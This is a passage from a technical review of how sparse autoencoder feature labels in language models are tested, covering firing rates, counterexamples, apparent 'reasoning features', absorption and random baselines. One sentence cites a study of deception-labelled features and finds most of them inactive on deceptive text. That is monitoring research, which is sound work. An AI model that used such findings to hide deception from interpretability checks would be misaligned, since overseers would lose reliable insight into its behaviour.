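A value of 0.5 means activation doesn't help tell the classes apart, and a value of 1 means the feature activates more strongly on every wrong answer than on any right one. Feature C is active on the wrong answer and silent on the right one in 36% of pairs (0.4 × 0.9), and the reverse is true in 6%. In the remaining 58%, it is active on both or silent on both. If activations are about equally strong in the two classes, each of these pairs counts as half on average, so the total is 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65.

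AUROC can also miss a feature that is specific to one class, because most features are inactive on most texts. A feature active on 2% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones would have an AUROC of only 0.51. Such a feature is easy to recognise from its firing rates, the share of each class on which it is active. So a class count for the top spans needs both the firing rates and a measure such as AUROC beside it.

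Firing rates also show whether a feature stays inactive on much of the class its label names. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined features automatically labeled as related to deception and found that most of them stayed inactive on most of the deceptive texts. Judging such a label also requires the firing rate on honest text, because a feature that rarely fires on lies may still fire far less often on anything else.

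### Class counts in practice

Some papers already print firing counts next to their labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for AI-written peer reviews built from SAE features, and lists how many human and AI-written reviews contain each of the most influential features.

| Label, shortened | Human reviews | AI-written reviews |
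|---|---|---|
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Double colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| "See", directing the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |

These counts include every review in which the feature was active, however weakly. The feature for "potential" was active in six times as many AI-written reviews as human ones. Its 20 top spans could still all come from human reviews, because 15,012 of those activated it.

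None of the labels mentions AI or human authorship. Someone who looked only at the class counts might have called the first feature "AI-written text". "The word 'potential'" is a less exciting label but probably a better one, since human reviewers use the word too. Dugan and colleagues ranked the features by how much removing each one changed the detector's output, so the lopsided counts in the table aren't typical of SAE features.

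*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) compares classes with interpretations more directly, for two features of an image model. It lists the ten classes that activate each feature most and the percentage of images in each class on which the feature is present. The classes for feature 511 are mostly gull-like, which fits the interpretation that it represents gulls. The proposed interpretation of feature 3067 is an attribute of the head or throat that several classes share. The class labels can't test this properly, because the interpretation predicts a mixed list of classes, and a feature with no clear meaning would also produce one. A better test would need labels for heads and throats.

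Comparable tables for text seem to be rare, where the classes of a feature's top spans are set against the paper's own interpretation. The nearest equivalent is SAEfarer, which Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built to study models that sort texts into categories (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*). Their main example is a model that classifies news articles as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech.

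For each feature, SAEfarer displays the top snippets with their true and predicted classes. A table beside them shows true against predicted classes for all the articles that activate the feature, and users can compare it with the base rates in the same table for the whole dataset. Another plot shows the model's average prediction at each level of activation. The tool therefore covers the rest of the distribution as well as the top spans. However, when it ranks features by their link to a class or an error, it counts an article with a barely active token the same as one with a very strong activation. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding rankings that weight strong activations more heavily.

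Five doctoral students tried the tool, and some found features active mostly on articles where the model's prediction didn't match the label. They couldn't tell from the short snippets whether the model or the label was wrong, so they asked to see whole articles.

Two of the paper's examples show that a class count can miss a change in subject. The six strongest snippets for one feature concern weapons, nearly all of them nuclear. Five have the true class World and one has Business. If each class made up a quarter of the articles, five or more of six would come from World by chance about once in 200 times. Six weaker activations of the same feature are all World, but the subject has broadened to troops, attacks and international conflict, so "nuclear weapons" no longer describes the snippets.

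For the other feature, the six strongest snippets are about space shuttles and all belong to Sci/Tech. Four of the six weaker snippets are also from Sci/Tech. One of the two exceptions begins "spaceship one soars to", which fits a spacecraft interpretation but comes from an article filed under World. The other is about food and contains the word "shuttled". A count by class treats both exceptions as evidence against the interpretation, although only the food snippet fails to fit it.

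News categories are too broad to distinguish "nuclear weapons" from "international conflict", or "spacecraft" from "the word 'shuttle'". A researcher would need articles about nuclear power stations and about wars fought without nuclear weapons for the first pair, and texts about a rocket launch and a shuttle bus for the second.

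## Testing a reading with texts made to break it

On Neuronpedia, GPT-5 had labeled one feature of Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs" ending in "-s". He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this label in *SAEExplainer* with a sentence about an analyst who checks some figures, signs a report and sends it to the finance team. The sentence contains three such verbs, but the feature's activation was 0. Their own label was film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three titles like *The Dog Hates Mondays* produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value stored on Neuronpedia.

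"Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so GPT-5's label may well have been true of the spans it came from, but it was far too broad. The new label needs more testing, because the successful sentence contained both film titles and the word "Hates". Testing "My sister hates Mondays" and a film called *The Dog Loves Mondays* would show whether the feature activates only when both are present.

### Two kinds of counterexample

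A text contradicts a feature's label if it activates the feature without containing the concept, or contains the concept without activating the feature. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two test sentences for backtracking, which means giving up on one approach and trying another. "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait", a word that often accompanies backtracking, but doesn't describe backtracking. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without using that word. If a feature labelled "backtracking" activates on the first sentence but not the second, it is probably a feature for "wait".

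When a feature activates on text that lacks the concept in its label, its precision falls, and the label is usually too narrow or names the wrong thing. Its sensitivity falls when it fails to activate on text that contains the concept, often because the label is too broad, as with the verbs.

To score a label, He and colleagues have a language model write texts that fit it and record the feature's highest activation on them. Because all these texts contain the concept, they can expose a label that is too broad but not one that is too narrow. For example, if a feature labelled as "hates" in film titles responded to every use of the word, the texts written to fit the label would still activate it.

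Many labels do poorly even on this one-sided test. He and colleagues measured how reliably texts written from a label activate its feature, on two layers of each of three models. Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 16% and 38%. Labels from a model that He and colleagues had trained to write labels scored between 27% and 58%. Higher scores are to be expected from this model, since it was trained to prefer labels whose texts produce high activations.

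### A hundred candidates for reasoning

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for both kinds of counterexample on a large scale. Several earlier studies had identified "reasoning features" by picking the features whose activations differed most between texts in which a model works through a problem and texts in which it doesn't. But the texts with reasoning also contain more phrases like "wait" and "first, I need to", so the comparison doesn't show whether a feature responds to the reasoning or to the phrases.

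Ma and colleagues began with the same kind of comparison. They took reasoning texts from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions (s1K) and one of general questions with written reasoning (General Inquiry), and ordinary web text from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut them to 64 tokens. For each feature, they took the maximum activation in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$:

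$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the average scores on reasoning and non-reasoning texts, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. If a feature averages 5 on reasoning texts and 3 on web text, with a pooled standard deviation of 2, then $d$ is 1. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

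A configuration is one combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each configuration, the 100 features with the highest $d$ became the candidates. The main experiments had 14 configurations, covering three layers of each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer of a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Another eight configurations, in the appendices, covered older models and other ways of ranking the features.

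The candidates separated the two kinds of text only moderately well, with an average $d$ that ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. AUROC averaged 0.67 in the two configurations for which Ma and colleagues report it, so the reasoning text had the higher activation in about two of every three pairs. The two reasoning datasets also produced different candidates. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features on one dataset were in the top 100 on the other. This small overlap already counts against reading most of the candidates as features for reasoning in general, although some might represent a kind of reasoning that only one dataset contains.

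### Adding words to ordinary text

Ma and colleagues then tested whether a few words alone could activate each candidate, a method they call token injection. They found the tokens, pairs and triples on which the feature had its highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted some of these into 500 passages of web text and measured how far the activations rose above those on passages without insertions. They did this in eight ways, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or using them to replace random words. They classified each feature using the result from whichever way had the largest effect.

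The table adds up the results of the 14 main configurations. Some features appear in it twice because they were candidates on both datasets.

| Largest effect of an insertion | Cohen's $d$ | Candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) | 14–25% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) | 10–55% |

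Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of the candidates in each configuration responded to inserted tokens. The range would be 29% to 75% if only medium and large effects were counted.

Small effects are weak evidence against a reasoning label. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a passage with inserted tokens had a higher activation than one without in 56% of pairs, compared with 50% if the insertion had no effect. A feature that tracked reasoning might respond that much to "wait", since the word is some evidence that reasoning will follow. A large effect is harder to explain in this way. Most of the responses in Gemma 2 2B, one of the additional models, were small. On General Inquiry, 43 of its 100 candidates responded, but only eight had a medium or large effect.

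Choosing the largest of eight effects could also inflate the count. Chance adds little, because with 500 passages in each group an unaffected feature would reach 0.2 with any one method only about once in 1,300 attempts. But the count includes every feature that at least one kind of insertion can activate, which may be more than a typical insertion would. In the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues compare the methods, placing tokens at the start had the largest effect for 70% of the features. None of the eight methods inserted random words, so it is hard to tell the effect of the particular words inserted from the effect of putting something odd at the start of a passage.

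For the same configuration, Ma and colleagues report that the candidates' average activation rose from 417 on plain web text to 550 with inserted tokens, close to the 558 on reasoning texts. They describe this as parity, but the median rose from 26 to only 69, less than half the 144 on reasoning texts.

### Counterexamples written by a model

Inserted tokens had a negligible effect on 364 candidates. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per configuration, 248 in all, with texts that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for each feature. They gave Gemini the feature's top tokens and several strongly activating passages, with the activation at each token, and asked it to propose what pattern the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two sets of five texts:

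- texts that contain the proposed pattern but no reasoning;
- paraphrases of activating passages that keep the reasoning but change the wording.

A text without reasoning counted as a false positive only if its activation exceeded half of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative only if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. With these thresholds, a slight change in activation could not produce either kind of failure. The process ran for up to ten rounds and ended early once Gemini had produced three false positives and three false negatives.

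One feature in Gemma 3 4B was strongly active on a passage that works out how many stickers Jane has left if she starts with 7 and gives 4 away. It was also strongly active on a text about someone who "comprehensively filtered the water supply" and then "thoroughly inspected the storage tanks". It was barely active on a plain statement that you subtract 4 from 7. Gemini concluded that the feature detects a first-person template full of words like "effectively", "thoroughly" and "first".

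Ma and colleagues required a reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on text that merely sounds like reasoning, and remain active on paraphrases that keep the reasoning. Gemini judged that none of the 248 features met all three criteria, and it classified 236 of them with high confidence as detecting something else. It also rejected all 126 features it examined in the additional configurations.

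### Why training might favour the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why an SAE might learn "wait" more easily than reasoning. They describe the activation vector of a reasoning text with a simplified model:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The first term is a cue, such as the word "wait", that always points in the same direction. The second stands for everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, including phrasing and steps. It varies at random across $n$ other directions, so its size along any one of them is typically about $b/\sqrt{n}$.

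An L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ reduces the size of the activation along each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses $\lambda/2$ once. The varied part loses up to $\lambda/2$ in every direction, and with enough directions almost nothing is left. The theorem states that its expected squared length after the penalty is at most

$$b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

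where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda/2$ is 0.2. The cue then shrinks from 1 to 0.8, however many other directions there are. With 4 other directions, the varied part keeps about half of its squared length. With 100, it keeps about 1%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-K encoders, which have too few places for a hundred small activations.

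However, this model assumes that pieces of reasoning have nothing in common except the cue. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, the penalty would preserve that direction as easily as it preserves "wait". The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would learn the cue if reasoning has no direction of its own, but it doesn't establish whether reasoning has one. Ma and colleagues treat the theory as motivation for their experiments and don't claim that it proves their result.

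### Could any feature have passed?

A persistent search can find exceptions to many sound labels. Gemini could write 50 paraphrases in ten rounds, and only three had to fail. A feature that stayed active on 90% of paraphrases, which most people would consider very good, would still have about an 89% chance of failing on three or more of the 50.

But most of the reported searches were short. Ma and colleagues tested 248 features and report the number of rounds for 153. Three-quarters of those needed at most two rounds, which means at most ten texts of each kind. The same good feature would fail on three or more of ten paraphrases only about 7% of the time, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the result. The paraphrases might still be unusually hard, because Gemini wrote them to avoid whatever pattern it had proposed.

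The definition of reasoning is a more serious problem. In one text that Gemini classed as non-reasoning, the writer plans how to critique a novel, starting with "I need to formulate a structured approach". Someone could reasonably call that reasoning. Conversely, the passage about Jane's stickers shows somebody working out which operation to use, while its paraphrase states the method as if it were already known. If "reasoning" means deliberating step by step, the paraphrase may have removed some of it. Other counterexamples are more convincing, such as instructions for wrapping china, which activated a feature that had also been active on multiplication. In the published examples, Gemini both wrote and judged the texts. A blind human check of whether each text contained reasoning would have made the classifications more reliable.

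The study also has no positive control in its main experiments or its appendices. A positive control would be a feature whose label is already well supported, put through the same tests. For example, one could ask Gemini to try to break the label "Golden Gate Bridge" by describing the bridge without naming it and by writing about other bridges in similar language. If that feature also failed, the score of none out of 248 would reflect the difficulty of the test more than anything about reasoning.

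Wang and colleagues provide the closest thing to a positive control. They trained an SAE on the average activation vector of a whole passage instead of on single tokens, and report that it detected 66% of backtracking after they removed the cue words, while two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. This suggests that the model represents backtracking apart from the cue words, and that ordinary SAEs mostly fail to capture it. But the 66% means little unless the false alarm rate is low, and Gemini's tests might break the passage-level features too.

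On this evidence, higher activation on reasoning texts isn't enough to call a feature a reasoning feature, and a feature that responds strongly to three inserted words probably needs a different label. The evidence that reasoning features are generally absent is weaker. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. They allow that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that many features might together represent reasoning.

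### The earlier claim

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), Galichin and colleagues looked for features that were selectively active on a set of words associated with reasoning. This is a sensible start, because models that reason at length do use such words when they reconsider a step. Ma and colleagues accept that this and similar work gives strong evidence that SAEs find directions that separate reasoning-style text from other text, but they question whether the features represent the reasoning or the style.

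They also used Galichin and colleagues' SAE for the Llama model. This SAE was trained partly on reasoning texts, so it seems a likely place to find reasoning features. Between 59% and 77% of its candidate features responded to inserted tokens. Gemini examined 40 of the others and rejected them all, but seven of the 12 cases in the main experiments in which Gemini was not highly confident came from this SAE.

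Ma and colleagues chose these candidates by Cohen's $d$, so they did not directly test the features that Galichin and colleagues had selected. Token injection would also be a poor test of those features, because features chosen for being active on certain words should respond when those words are inserted. A more informative test would use the words in texts that involve no reconsidering, such as "Please wait by the entrance".

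Other researchers have steered supposed reasoning features and found that the model reasoned at greater length or became more confident. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature for the word "wait" could have the same effects. If the model writes "wait" more often, it may go back over its work only because rechecking usually follows that word.

Their own steering experiment adds little evidence about whether the features represent reasoning. They amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time and at a single strength. Accuracy on a benchmark of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal or as degradations, but guessing among four options would give 25%, so steering with two of the features probably damaged the answers themselves. That could happen whether or not the features represented reasoning.

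### Sensitivity without a label

When a feature does not activate on a text that fits its label, the label may be too broad, as with the verbs, or the feature may miss some cases of a concept that it otherwise tracks. The sensitivity test of Tian and colleagues separates these two explanations because GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new texts per feature from activating examples alone, without a label. When they tried adding automatic labels to the prompt, fewer of the new texts activated the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

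They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Only 2,061 were left after they excluded features that had too few examples or often failed to activate on their own shortened examples. The results therefore cover fairly common features that need little context, and rarer or more complicated ones might do worse.

Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated interpretability score. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, so chance may account for some of the 82 features that combined a high score with low sensitivity. If all 1,347 high-scoring features had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 would still activate on five texts or fewer. But chance can't explain the 23 that activated on two or fewer, since fewer than one feature in 10,000 would do so at that sensitivity.

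Tian and colleagues included the controls that the reasoning study lacks. Their human raters judged 102 texts blind: 62 near-misses, which resembled the examples but had not activated the feature, 24 real activating examples, and 16 texts written for a different feature. The raters called 23 of the 24 real examples indistinguishable or closely related, but none of the 16 texts written for other features. They judged only one of the 62 near-misses unrelated. The raters could therefore tell which texts fit the examples, and most of the near-misses did.

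GPT-4.1-mini might also have copied the examples, which would make sensitivity look too high. To check, Tian and colleagues compared the wording where the feature should activate. A generated text and a real example shared a run of five or more tokens there in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real examples, so copying at that length was not a problem.

They also found that features in wider dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The same decline appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested.

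### Feature absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues studied in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It can happen when one concept is a special case of another. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with "s" and a feature for the word "short". Training can make the general feature inactive on "short", even though the word starts with "s".

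This happens because training for sparsity favours using one feature over two. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and reconstructing the activation vector for "short" requires an activation of 1 from each. The L1 penalty is then $\lambda \times 2$. If training changes the direction of the "short" feature to the sum of the two original directions, that feature can reconstruct the vector alone. Because the new direction has a length of $\sqrt{2}$, the penalty falls to about $\lambda \times 1.41$. With a Top-K encoder, the change frees one of the $k$ places. The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, so nothing in the training loss favours keeping the general feature active.

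The "starts with s" feature might still activate on "seven", "sun" and "silver", and all its top spans would fit the label. It might have perfect precision. But it would not activate on "short" or any other word whose own feature had absorbed the first letter. If only a few words were affected, someone who tested the label on a random sample of words might not notice.

Absorption makes it harder to tell what it means when a feature doesn't fire. "Short" is a counterexample to the label "starts with s", but a more accurate label would be "starts with s, except for certain words that have their own feature", rather than something about meaning or spelling. The reasoning study could have run into the same problem. If a feature for reasoning didn't fire on a paraphrase about arithmetic because a more specific feature fired instead, it would fail the criterion about paraphrases even though its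 label was roughly right. Absorption could also help explain why sensitivity falls in wider dictionaries, since these have more specific features to absorb the general ones.

### When other features take the place

A feature in a Top-K SAE can also become inactive even when its own score hasn't changed, because other features now score higher and fill the $k$ places. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested how this affects paraphrases. They trained three SAEs on GPT-2 for each combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, and measured how often a feature active on a text was also active on a paraphrase of it.

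| Value of $k$ | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Sensitivity fell as $k$ increased, while dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. SAEs with a larger $k$ reconstructed better, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error alone would have favored those whose rare features were least stable.

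The near-ties in the third column may explain this. In a near-tie, the lowest-scoring feature inside the cutoff scored less than 0.01 above the highest-scoring feature outside it, so a slight change in wording could swap them. Huang and colleagues describe a feature that ranked 128th on one text, just inside the cutoff, and 155th on the paraphrase. Across all features, 94% of the activations closest to the cutoff disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

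These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries and slightly higher sensitivity when more features were active, but the two studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues based their new texts mostly on a feature's strongest activations, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation, including the weakest. A larger $k$ allows more weak activations, which are the most likely to disappear. The fall from 0.645 to 0.497 may therefore be weak evidence of how reliable a feature is where it is strongly active.

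The measurement method also limits how far the result applies. Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before encoding them, although SAEs normally encode single tokens. Their "rare" features were active on between 0.5% and 5% of the activation vectors, which is not very rare. The Arabic feature on Neuronpedia was active on 0.014% of tokens, and a feature that infrequent would have been left out of the averages.

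To test their explanation further, they added a term to the training loss that keeps the features active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase of that text. On new texts, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction error barely changed. The gain was less than two percentage points on a Qwen model, and there was none on Gemma 2 9B, where near-ties were less common.

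When a feature in a Top-K SAE doesn't activate on a paraphrase, anyone testing its label can check the feature's score before the encoder selects the top k. If the score has fallen close to zero, the paraphrase has probably removed whatever the feature was responding to, and the label should be rechecked. If the score has hardly changed and the feature has only dropped in rank from 128th to 155th, the paraphrase is weak evidence against the label.

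## What chance alone produces

To judge a label that fits 18 of 20 top spans, or scores 0.9 on an automated test, we need to know how a meaningless feature would have scored. Patterns in the text can make a feature's spans look coherent even if the language model has learned nothing. A search through thousands of features will also find some that match a class by chance.

Neuroscientists demonstrated the second problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on an untrained BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's internal measurements correlated with whether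 a film review was positive (p < 0.05). According to the paper, a standard correction should remove these correlations, but the problem is harder when an effect is large compared with chance and yet no larger than in a randomised network.

### SAEs trained on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each.

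| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Redrawn weights | All the weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Redrawn weights, original embeddings | All the weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Step 0 | All the weights, as they were before training began |
| Control | The vector for each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs, in a trained model |

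For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label from the feature's strongest examples. It then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained version.

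Random weights can preserve information about tokens because of how matrix multiplication works. Suppose an input vector is the sum of two concept directions with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$:

$$W(z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2) = z_1(W\mathbf{d}_1) + z_2(W\mathbf{d}_2)$$

Only the directions have changed, so if $\mathbf{d}_1$ was the direction for "Arabic", an SAE trained on the output can still learn a feature that activates on that word. Real layers also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps roughly preserved this sparse structure and might even strengthen it. The control has no such structure to preserve, because "Arabic" gets a different vector each time.

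The features an SAE finds in a random network may not be mistakes. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network performs a simple computation, passing on information about its input, and that the SAE may be describing this computation accurately. A feature for "Arabic" in a random network could have perfect precision and sensitivity, but its top spans would show only that the word occurs in the corpus and that the network represents it differently from other words, which it would do without any training.

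### Single words and abstract features

Another reply is that the scores are similar because easy labels score well. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one researcher argued that SAEs on random networks still learn features for single tokens, which are the easiest features for a language model to label and score. The thread also quotes a 2023 control by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features responded to one token, such as "span" or "nature". The rest activated on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the researchers could not find labels that made much sense for them.

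Heap and colleagues measured something close to this difference. For each feature, they added up the activation on each distinct token in its top examples and calculated the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. This entropy is low when a feature responds to only a few tokens. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, a difference that the average interpretability scores did not show.

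An abstract feature needs both varied tokens and a label that predicts its activations. High entropy alone isn't enough, since the control's features had high entropy throughout and their labels worked no better than chance. The invented feature for retractions does have varied tokens, with its ten peaks falling on seven different words, for an entropy of about 2.7 bits. There is no particular reason for a model with random weights and random embeddings to group "wait", "sorry" and "actually". A model with random weights but trained embeddings might group them, because words used in similar ways tend to have similar vectors.

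Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, compares SAEs for trained and random versions of Pythia-1B at one layer. The SAEs for the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, but much higher on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a known concept.

If every top span of a feature contains the word "Arabic", a random network could have produced the same list, so the list is no evidence that the model learned anything about Arabic. A feature labelled "transit infrastructure" is harder to explain this way, because trains, ferries and wormholes share no word. Running the same corpus through a randomised copy of the model would show whether that copy's SAE has a similar feature.

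### Randomising the SAE instead

An SAE may fail to find the features of the model it was trained on, even if that model has learned a great deal. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined this by leaving the language model intact and fixing parts of the SAE at random values.

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
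| Frozen decoder | Every feature's direction | The encoder, and so what activates each feature |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine what each feature responds to | The activation threshold and the directions |

The headline interpretability score is 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for the closest baseline, the soft-frozen decoder. To compute the score, a language model used a feature's label to classify 100 text sequences, half of which activated the feature. The score is the share it classified correctly, so guessing would give 0.5. The next table gives the other main results for one type of SAE on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

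| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reconstructs. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

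Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. The baseline scores in their abstract, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing, come from different baselines in the table. They ran 30 comparisons across layers, models and baselines, with three training runs each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for causal editing. A non-significant difference between sets of three runs is weak evidence that two methods are equal.

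The soft-frozen decoder is also not entirely random, because training can still change its directions. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could bring a feature much closer to a meaningful direction than chance would. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines which spans rank highest. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for a component of 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This suggests that the metrics don't depend on learning the right directions.

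The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for anyone reading top spans, because training can change a feature's activation threshold but not the direction it responds to. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Random directions in a trained model can therefore produce readable features fairly often, much as they produced coherent top-ten lists in BERT. The spans may well reflect something the model has learned, but their coherence doesn't show that the SAE found a unit the model uses.

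### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data in which they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added together about 20 of them, at varying strengths, to make each activation vector. They made some directions active thousands of times as often as others, to imitate how greatly concepts in real text differ in frequency. Then they trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features per vector.

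All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, a Top-K SAE, recovered 43%. In a simpler version of the experiment, where all features were equally common, the Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the others recovered three out of 3,200. The Top-K SAE did not keep this advantage on Gemma, where its random baselines again performed almost as well as it did.

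The 71% and 9% figures are compatible because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, and with the frequencies used here, the most common 9% account for about 59% of all activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data well while missing most of the rare features. This suggests that labels based on top spans need more caution for rare concepts than for common ones. The size of the problem in real models is uncertain, because the artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in text.

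A related check compares two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points. If they learn the same features, those features are less likely to be accidents of training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares this agreement with that between random dictionaries. In runs with limited computing power, the reconstruction error seemed to have levelled off while the similarity between the two SAEs' directions was still within 1.5% of the random level.

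### How many striking features a search finds by luck

Probing with one feature also involves a search. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 features, and the test used whichever feature best separated examples of a concept from the rest. Korznikov and colleagues note that in a dictionary this large, some features will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The same applies to counting top spans by class. Suppose a researcher has equal numbers of right and wrong answers and a dictionary of 16,384 features, none of which has anything to do with correctness. She counts the wrong answers in every feature's top 20. One unrelated feature has 15 or more about 2% of the time, so if each list were 20 independent draws, she should expect

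$$16{,}384 \times 0.0207 \approx 339$$

features with at least that many.

| Wrong answers in the top 20 | Chance for one unrelated feature | Expected number among 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 0.021 | 339 |
| 17 or more | 0.0013 | 21 |
| 18 or more | 0.0002 | 3.3 |
| 19 or more | 0.00002 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.016 |

If features for right answers would have interested her just as much, the first figure doubles to 678. She could fill a paper with features that have 15 to 18 wrong answers in their top 20 by chance alone, each illustrated with four or five apt quotations.

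Real features often share top spans, so the actual number could be far from 339. If one odd answer appears in the top 20 of hundreds of features, its class affects all those counts. A shuffled-label test accounts for this. The researcher keeps the lists as they are, reassigns "right" and "wrong" at random among the answers, and counts again. If none of 20 shuffles gives as many striking features as the real labels, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends shuffled labels among other easy-to-run checks. Shuffling doesn't correct for differences in topic or length between the classes, because it removes those differences too.

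### Bonferroni correction and its cost

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positives at or below the original level. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. Only 20 wrong answers out of 20 would meet this threshold.

This excludes most real links as well. If wrong answers make up 90% of the spans that strongly activate a feature, its top 20 will be perfect only 12% of the time. If the share is 75%, this falls to 0.3%. Reading more spans helps:

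| Spans per feature | Needed to pass | Chance that a feature with a true share of 75% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 41 | 16% |
| 100 | 73 | 72% |

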